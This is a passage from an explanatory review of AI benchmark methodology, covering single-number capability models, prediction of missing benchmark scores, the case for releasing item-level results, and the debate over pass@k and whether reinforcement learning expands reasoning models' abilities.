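*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* applies the two-parameter model to average scores. Each model m has a capability C_m, and each benchmark b has a difficulty D_b and a slope α_b:

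score = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), where σ converts log-odds back into a probability.

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The data were 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four fifths of the possible scores were missing. One capability value per model explained an average of 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40. GPT-4's capability was 1.60 and GPT-5's was 2.65.

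Those percentages describe scores that the method had already used. A stronger test is whether capability predicts something outside the data, such as a model's time horizon. This is the length of task the model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a person. A straight line from capability to the logarithm of the time horizon accounted for 85% of the variation. When single benchmarks were used in place of capability, the median was 62% across the 18 with enough data.

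The formula also ranks models in the same order on every benchmark, and some results don't fit that order. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a programming test, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, tested how well known scores predict missing ones. They collected 2,604 public scores of 84 models on 133 benchmarks, which filled 23.3% of the table. Their method, BenchPress, works in four steps:

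1. Convert percentage scores to log-odds and put all the benchmarks on a common scale.
2. Give each model and each benchmark an offset, as in the Rasch model.
3. Add a correction, which multiplies two numbers for the model by two numbers for the benchmark and sums the products.
4. Convert the result back to an ordinary score.

When Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's known scores and predicted them, the median error was 4.6 points, or about 7.8% of the true score. Corrections with more than two numbers predicted hidden scores less accurately in their tests. With only five benchmark scores known for each model, the median error was 3.9 points, but this figure counts the five known scores as perfect predictions. They also chose the five benchmarks that worked best on the same table.

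Predicting a new model's scores is harder. For each of 27 models, the predictions used its known scores and data only from models released earlier. The median error was 9.2 points with one known score and 4.8 with five, again counting known scores as perfect predictions.

Most of the regularity comes from a single dimension. In parts of the table with no missing scores, one dimension accounted for 78% to 90% of the variation between models, and two accounted for 91% to 98%. These parts were small, and one had only six models. In the completed table, scores on all 133 benchmarks rose with the first dimension, which ranks models by general strength. The second dimension separated benchmarks for programming and long documents from those for web search and competition mathematics. Zeng and Papailiopoulos cite a 2024 finding by Ilić and Gignac that one factor accounted for 85% of the variation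 among 591 models on 12 benchmarks.

Public scores may exaggerate the pattern. About four fifths of those in the table came from the models' own developers, who may choose to publish favourable results. Prediction errors of a few points also partly reflect differences in prompts and settings, so better data could make the predictions look more or less accurate.

### Regular averages and irregular items

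Two models can disagree on thousands of items and still have predictable totals, because most of their disagreements cancel out. Only one of Phi and DeepSeek got each of 2,158 items right. If each of those items had been equally likely to be answered correctly by either one, their totals would typically differ by about √2,158, or 46 answers, which is 0.8% of the test. Larger blocks of items can cancel too. Phi got 90 more answers right than DeepSeek on adjective order and 85 fewer on geometric shapes.

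How much of the variation in scores a single number explains also depends on the range of models. Zeng and Papailiopoulos's table runs from models with 1 billion parameters to GPT-5.5, so scores on most benchmarks vary widely. Suppose differences in general ability produce a standard deviation of 20 points, and each model's particular strengths and weaknesses produce one of about 5 points. Ability then accounts for 400/(400 + 25), or 94%, of the variation. Among a few leading models, where differences in ability produce a standard deviation of only 5 points, ability accounts for half.

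BenchPress is less reliable at ordering models whose scores are close. Its median accuracy across benchmarks was 92.1% for pairs of models whose true scores were at least 5 points apart, and 83.8% for all pairs. If these medians held for the pairs as a whole, it would order closer pairs correctly only about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

One number therefore works well for tracking progress over several years or reducing hundreds of models to a shortlist. It can also spare a developer from running dozens of benchmarks on every intermediate version of a model. But choosing between two shortlisted models usually requires results on items like those they will process in use. In the simulated antibiotic study, for example, overall accuracy did not show that an annotator's errors depended on the drug.

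Burnell and colleagues describe an AI system for breast cancer screening that did better overall than six radiologists but missed several cancers that all six had found. A hospital that saw only the averages might replace its radiologists with the system, but the individual cases give it a reason to use both.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos point out that running a predictable benchmark can still reveal new kinds of failure or show that test questions have leaked into training data, so they do not argue that these benchmarks are unnecessary. A prediction from older models' scores would miss a weakness that none of those models had.

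### Publishing results for each item

In *Science* in 2023, Burnell and colleagues asked researchers to publish each system's result on every test item, along with the item's label and any known features. They also asked for scores broken down by those features, and for benchmarks that vary them systematically. They suggested that journals and funders could require this, and that a citable identifier for each set of results would give some credit to the people who produced it. They recognized that researchers have reasons to resist, since preparing the data takes work and other people might find flaws in the system or publish the next discovery first.

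Many more evaluation results are public in 2026, but most are still averages. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a shared format and a public collection of results for 22,235 models on 2,273 benchmarks. Results on single items go in an optional file, and Batzner and colleagues describe such data as rare. The OpenEval archive holds item-level responses, but for only 11 to 252 models per dataset.

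Even the averages are often published without the details needed to compare them. In *Every Eval Ever*, 98% of the records omit the software or service that ran the model. Llama 65B has published MMLU scores of 63.7 and 48.8 because two evaluators used different testing software.

Item-level records make such discrepancies easier to trace than averages, which show only that the scores differ. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 benchmarks and compared the new results with the official ones item by item. On one reasoning test, the official record for a Pythia model contained empty answers, all marked wrong, while the rerun produced real answers and a low but non-zero score. On another test, the two runs had used different questions because a change in the data software had reordered the rows.

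Repeating evaluations also costs far more than sharing their results. Batzner and colleagues conservatively estimate that reproducing the runs in their collection would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, not counting repeated runs or tests of AI agents. The model's answers already exist when an evaluation ends, so releasing them only requires converting, checking and storing them. Combining results from many groups takes more sustained work, which no single group has much reason to fund.

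Later analysis also depends on what researchers release. Luo and colleagues could build their map because Hugging Face had published results for each item, but the records did not include the models' answers, so they could not check whether BgGPT always answered "Yes". They have not yet released their own code or processed tables.

The most serious objection is that published test questions can end up in training data, and then a high score may reflect memorization. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* replies that a public list of questions helps developers remove them from training data and outsiders detect leaks. That helps only if developers want to remove them. The paper also proposes keeping some questions secret, giving access only to verified researchers, or delaying publication for a fixed period, none of which depends on developers' goodwill.

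A benchmark's owner could also publish a table of right and wrong answers with numbers in place of the questions. That would be enough to measure disagreement between models, fit all the formulas above and draw the map without leaking any questions. But outsiders could not discover that the items in a cluster all had the answer "Yes" unless the table also included the correct answers, which would add little risk as long as the questions stayed secret. They still could not find wrong labels, because that requires reading the questions. Privacy is a firmer limit, since some medical test items are patients' records, and Burnell and colleagues accept that researchers cannot always release results on them.

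## Reasoning models given one attempt or many

A table of right and wrong answers usually records one attempt at each item, but a language model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. Let p be the probability that a model solves a given task on one attempt. The average score estimates E[p], the mean of p over all tasks. If the model gets k independent attempts at each task, two other averages matter:

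- pass@k = 1 − E[(1 − p)^k], the probability that at least one attempt succeeds
- pass^k = E[p^k], the probability that all k attempts succeed

Suppose model A always solves half of the tasks and never solves the others, while model B solves every task half of the time.

| | One attempt | At least one of five | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Model B | 50% | 97% | 3% |

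B is more useful to a programmer who can run tests on five attempts and keep one that passes. A is easier to rely on, because a user can learn which tasks it solves and trust it with those.

The average score is the first moment of the distribution of p, and pass^k is the k-th moment. If p has mean m and variance v, then pass^2 = m² + v and pass@2 = 2m − m² − v. Models A and B have the same mean, but v is 0.25 for A and 0 for B, so pass@2 is 50% for A and 75% for B. The values for all k together determine the distribution of p.

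The gap between the two measures can be large. Scores on *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, fell by a factor of two to three when all three attempts at a task had to succeed, rather than at least one.

To estimate pass@k, an evaluator makes n attempts at a task and counts the successes, c. Putting c/n into the formula in place of p gives estimates that are too low on average, as *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) shows. The unbiased estimate is

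1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k),

which is the share of all groups of k attempts, out of the n, that contain a success. For example, with p = 0.5 and n = k = 2, the true value is 75%. The simple formula averages 62.5%, and the unbiased one averages 75%.

The matching estimate of pass^k, C(c, k)/C(n, k), is also unbiased, but it can be very imprecise when k is close to n. *AgentWorld* (2026), a system for testing agents, gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 trials. The formula gives 2.2% for eight successes in a row, which *AgentWorld* treats as the chance that eight users will all be satisfied. If the agent's true success rate is 80%, that chance is 0.8^8, or 17%. The formula would give 20% after 9 successes and 100% after 10, and only its average over many evaluations is 17%.

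### Base models that overtake their trained versions

Developers train many reasoning models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts each training problem several times, a program checks the final answers, and an update makes the successful attempts more likely. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used pass@k to test whether this training lets a model solve new problems or only makes it succeed more often on problems it could already solve.

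For mathematics, they compared Llama-3.1-8B and the 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 with the same models after reinforcement learning. The six test sets ranged from school problems to AIME 2024, a hard competition, and the models made up to 1,024 attempts at each problem. The versions trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems on one attempt, but the base models caught up and then solved more after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher with 128 attempts per problem. The pattern was the same for programming and for mathematics problems with pictures.

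Training made success rates near 100% more common and rates of 10% or 20% less common, but it left more problems with no successes. It therefore moved the models from something like B towards something like A, while raising the average. In one run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

Yue and colleagues conclude that a trained model's reasoning stays within the limits of its base model. On AIME 2024, the base model could solve nearly every problem the trained model solved. It also gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, though they checked this on only two problems. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written solutions, did raise the success rate at every number of attempts.

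*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found similar evidence on GSM8K, the set of school problems. It took 29 problems that a small model failed before training and solved afterwards. Given 64 attempts at each, the original model solved all 29.

This evidence shows where many of the gains come from, but it does not establish a limit on what training can achieve. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that pass@k describes repeated attempts by the current model and "neither predicts nor bounds the performance achievable after training".

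### Guesses and flawed reasoning

A base model might overtake its trained version through lucky guesses. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a set of probability problems with only 30 different answers. The base model solved every problem at least once in 8,192 attempts, but guessing uniformly at random among the 30 answers would have a 99% chance of solving any given problem within 128 attempts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so the same kind of guessing would solve about 64% of the problems within 1,024 attempts.

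Dragoi and colleagues instead measure Cover@τ, the share of problems that a model solves on at least a fraction τ of its attempts. If G(τ) is this share, then

pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) G(τ) dτ.

The average threshold under these weights is 1/(k + 1), so pass@256 mostly reflects whether success rates exceed a fraction of a percent. Dragoi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on five kinds of mathematics problem and tested it on unfamiliar variants:

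| | One attempt | Solved at least 20% of the time | Solved at least 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 8.3% | 14.9% | 1.1% |
| GRPO, a standard method | 17.9% | 22.7% | 12.0% |
| KL-Cov, a method that preserves variety | 28.3% | 33.6% | 23.3% |

These results show a large gain in reliability, which Yue and colleagues do not dispute. Guessing can't explain their programming results, since a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. To check for guessing in mathematics, they read the solutions to problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the base model gave at least one solution with sound reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model did for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6.

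Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, checked reasoning on a larger scale. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with its trained version, DAPO-Qwen-32B, and had an 8-billion-parameter model judge each solution several times. On AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, the base model roughly caught up under ordinary pass@k, but the trained model kept a clear lead under CoT-Pass@K up to 1,024 attempts. The difference was small on two easier tests, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva.

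Their explanation is that if sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than flawed reasoning does, rewarding right answers favours sound reasoning on average. Their proof covers only the training problems, so it does not guarantee improvement on new ones.

The judge is the weak point of this experiment. Accepting flawed reasoning would shrink the measured gap, because a base model with many lucky answers gains the most. But if the judge rejects sound reasoning that is untidily written, it could create a gap. Wen and colleagues checked some difficult cases by hand. They tested only one publicly released trained model and their own reproduction of it.

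### Longer training

Another reply is that most experiments stopped training too early. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), from the chip company NVIDIA, reports gains of 14.7% on mathematics, 13.9% on programming and 54.8% on logic puzzles after about 16,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. These gains are on one attempt, so they could come from more reliably solving problems the base model could already sometimes solve. A related study, ProRL, makes the stronger claim that long training made some problems solvable that the base model had failed under extensive sampling, according to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026).

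Training for more steps eventually stops raising scores. *BroRL* (2025) continued training a ProRL model that had levelled off after 3,000 steps. Its mathematics score was 62.08 after 225 more steps and 62.02 after 535. Making more attempts at each training problem did raise the scores. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes that early training concentrates on solutions that already work, which can narrow the range of problems a model can solve, and that prolonged training can then widen that range.

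Gains and losses can occur in the same run. According to *Flat-RLVR* (2026), a model trained with a standard method could no longer solve 6.3% of the problems that the base model could solve, but it could solve 5.4% that the base model could not. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) selected problems that the base model had failed 256 times and found that some became solvable during training.

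Some apparent gains of this kind are luck. A problem that a model solves in 0.2% of attempts has a 60% chance of going unsolved in 256 attempts and a 40% chance of being solved in the next 256, even without training. A second experiment in *Understanding Diversity Collapse* avoids this by comparing results on whole test sets. Training only on problems that the model had failed in all eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's.

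### Which crossovers are real

*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) tests whether the pass@k curves really cross. Separate error bars at each k cannot settle this, because estimates at neighboring values, such as k = 50 and k = 51, use almost the same attempts. Yang's test requires the trained model to be clearly ahead at some k and clearly behind at a larger one, and it controls the error for the whole curve at once.

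Four of the trained models from Yue and colleagues' study visibly fell behind their base models, at between 25 and 74 attempts. Only one of these crossovers passed the significance test, and it did so narrowly and no longer passed after a correction for the number of models tested. The others could still be real, because tests like this often miss real losses. Yang estimates that, in one similar comparison, 1,000 problems with 256 attempts each would reveal a real loss only about a fifth of the time.

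Token limits also affected the result. Yang compared DeepScaleR-1.5B with its base model on the same 1,000 problems. A limit of 8,000 tokens cut off 31% of the base model's attempts and 12% of the trained model's, and the base model did not overtake the trained one within 64 attempts. A limit of 32,000 tokens cut off few attempts, and the base model clearly overtook the trained one.

Yang then used the higher limit on 1,060 competition problems that did not overlap with DeepScaleR's training set:

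| Trained model | Lead over base model, one attempt | Lead over base model, 128 attempts | Attempts at which it first falls behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 points | −2.0 points | 11 to 61 |
| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 points | −2.1 points | 12 to 63 |
| AceReason-7B | +5.3 points | +0.8 points | no clear loss |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 points | −0.1 points | no clear loss |

Longer training therefore did not prevent a crossover in ProRL-1.5B, at least on mathematics. This test did not include logic puzzles, where NVIDIA reported its largest gains.

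The losses came from a few problems. The base model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. ProRL solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other, so its average success rate on the pair rose from 11% to 41% even though it solved one fewer problem. In all, DeepScaleR never solved 33 problems that its base model had solved, and solved about 12 that its base model had not.

Chance accounts for some of these 33 lost problems, since a problem with a success rate of 1 in 128 has a 37% chance of going unsolved in 128 attempts. But across the lost problems, more than half of the trained models' attempts gave the same wrong answer to a given problem. In an earlier test of ProRL with a lower token limit, 13 of 22 lost problems remained unsolved after 4,352 attempts.

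In a controlled comparison, Yang trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B in five ways and tested each version on 3,000 new problems, with up to 4,096 attempts per problem. The four versions trained by reinforcement learning fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts. At 4,096, they solved 10 to 17 fewer problems than the base model, though none of these gaps was statistically clear. The fifth version, trained on written solutions, stayed ahead of the base model throughout and finished with a clear lead of 24 problems. This fits the earlier result on distillation, since written solutions can contain steps that the model would rarely find by itself.

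*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) explains such losses mathematically. In this account, a model uses the same set of strategies across problems, and training makes it more likely to choose the ones that succeed most often. Suppose one strategy solves 70% of problems, another solves the remaining 30%, and the base model uses each half of the time. Like model B, it then solves every problem in half of its attempts. If training makes it use the first strategy 90% of the time, pass@1 rises from 50% to 66%, while pass@5 falls from 97% to 82%.

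Liu proves that if each strategy is the only way to solve some problems, any gain in pass@1 must lower the success rate on at least one problem. A crossover follows if the problems the base model solves least often can be solved only by strategies with below-average success. The subtitle, "Every pass@1 Gain Has a pass@k Price", is broader than the theorem. If one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem, training can favour it without lowering the success rate on any problem. Liu checked the theorems on simulated strategies, so the results do not show how often real models meet these conditions.

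By late 2026, the evidence supports a narrower claim than Yue and colleagues made. Reinforcement learning can make a model fail a few problems it used to solve, but the clear losses are small compared with the gains on one attempt, and some models show none. A survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), similarly concludes that how severe the limitation is depends on the base model, the task and the length of training. It is still unclear how much ability such training can add. These comparisons used models with at most 32 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the leading models of 2026.

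### Scores against tokens and money

Pass@k counts attempts, but attempts can use different numbers of tokens. Suppose one model solves any task with probability 30% using 2,000 tokens, and another with probability 60% using 10,000. The second model does better when both get the same number of attempts. But with 10,000 tokens, the first model can make five attempts, which gives it an 83% chance of at least one success. It therefore does better when both use the same number of tokens, provided that someone can recognize a correct answer.

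McFadyen and colleagues plot scores against the total tokens used. For each run, they record how many tokens the model had used when it first reached its final score. The curve then shows what the model would have scored if they had stopped it at any smaller budget. One long run therefore provides a whole curve, although a model that knew it had a small budget might work differently.

In its summary of the study, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) says a budget can go to one long run, which lets an agent keep working, or to several parallel runs, which raise the chance that at least one succeeds. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that newer models gained more from large budgets, so tests with a small budget understate the progress between generations.

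Rankings can also reverse when the token budget changes. Guedes de Souza and Panisson found such a reversal on school mathematics, and they describe a benchmark's ranking as a family of orderings, one for each token budget. Yang found another on programming problems. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, DeepScaleR and ProRL beat their base model on one attempt and never clearly fell behind with more. With a limit of 2,000 tokens, they did worse than the base model at every number of attempts up to 64, because the limit cut off more of their attempts.

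Money is a common unit for comparing models with different prices. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, for a test of agents in unfamiliar interactive environments, plots scores against cost per task and connects each model's results at different reasoning levels. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, treats scores as a function of money, time or tokens so that it can compare an agent's curve with a person's.

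AISI found that the cost per success on difficult tasks first fell and then rose as the budget grew. For example, if an agent succeeds in 1% of $1 runs, 20% of $4 runs and 25% of $10 runs, each success costs $100, $20 and $40, respectively. The $10 runs still succeed most often, so the best choice depends on whether failures or tokens are more expensive.

### The price of measuring rare successes

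At large k, pass@k depends on tasks with very small p, which are the hardest to measure. Yang gives the example of two problems with success rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. In 256 attempts, a model will probably solve neither. In 4,096, it has a 98% chance of solving the first and a 4% chance of solving the second. No formula can reliably recover this difference from the 256 attempts. When Yang used results from 256 attempts to predict those at 4,096, the predictions had the wrong sign for two of the five trained models.

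Direct measurement takes a lot of computation. Yang used only the 700 hardest problems, but 4,096 attempts per problem from each of six models still required about 17 million solutions. Importance sampling, described earlier for rare harmful outputs, might reduce the number of attempts needed, but only if it can make correct solutions more likely.

Adding problems usually helps detect a crossover more than adding attempts does. Yang estimates that a test with about a million solutions would detect DeepScaleR's loss 88% of the time if it used 4,000 problems with 128 attempts by each model on each, but only 49% of the time with 1,000 problems and 512 attempts. More attempts reduce only the noise within each problem, while more problems also reduce the error from testing a particular selection of them.

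### Picking out the correct attempt

Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is correct, even if nobody could tell which one. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) distinguishes between producing a correct attempt and identifying it, and shows that as k grows, pass@k rises towards the share of problems the model can ever solve. Users benefit from that rise only if they can check the attempts. Yue and colleagues present pass@k as a measure of what a model could solve, not of how useful it is in practice.

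Without a checker, the usual method is to take the most common answer, which can make extra attempts harmful. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, a vote among many attempts is almost always wrong. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, 256 attempts have a 92% chance of including at least one right answer, but a vote will hardly ever select it. The base models' advantage at large k comes mostly from problems like this.

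An imperfect checker has a similar weakness when successes are rare. If 1% of attempts are correct, and the checker accepts every correct attempt but also 1% of the wrong ones, about half of the attempts it accepts are wrong. Software tests and proof checkers can have much lower error rates, so users can benefit most from hundreds of attempts in programming and formal mathematics.
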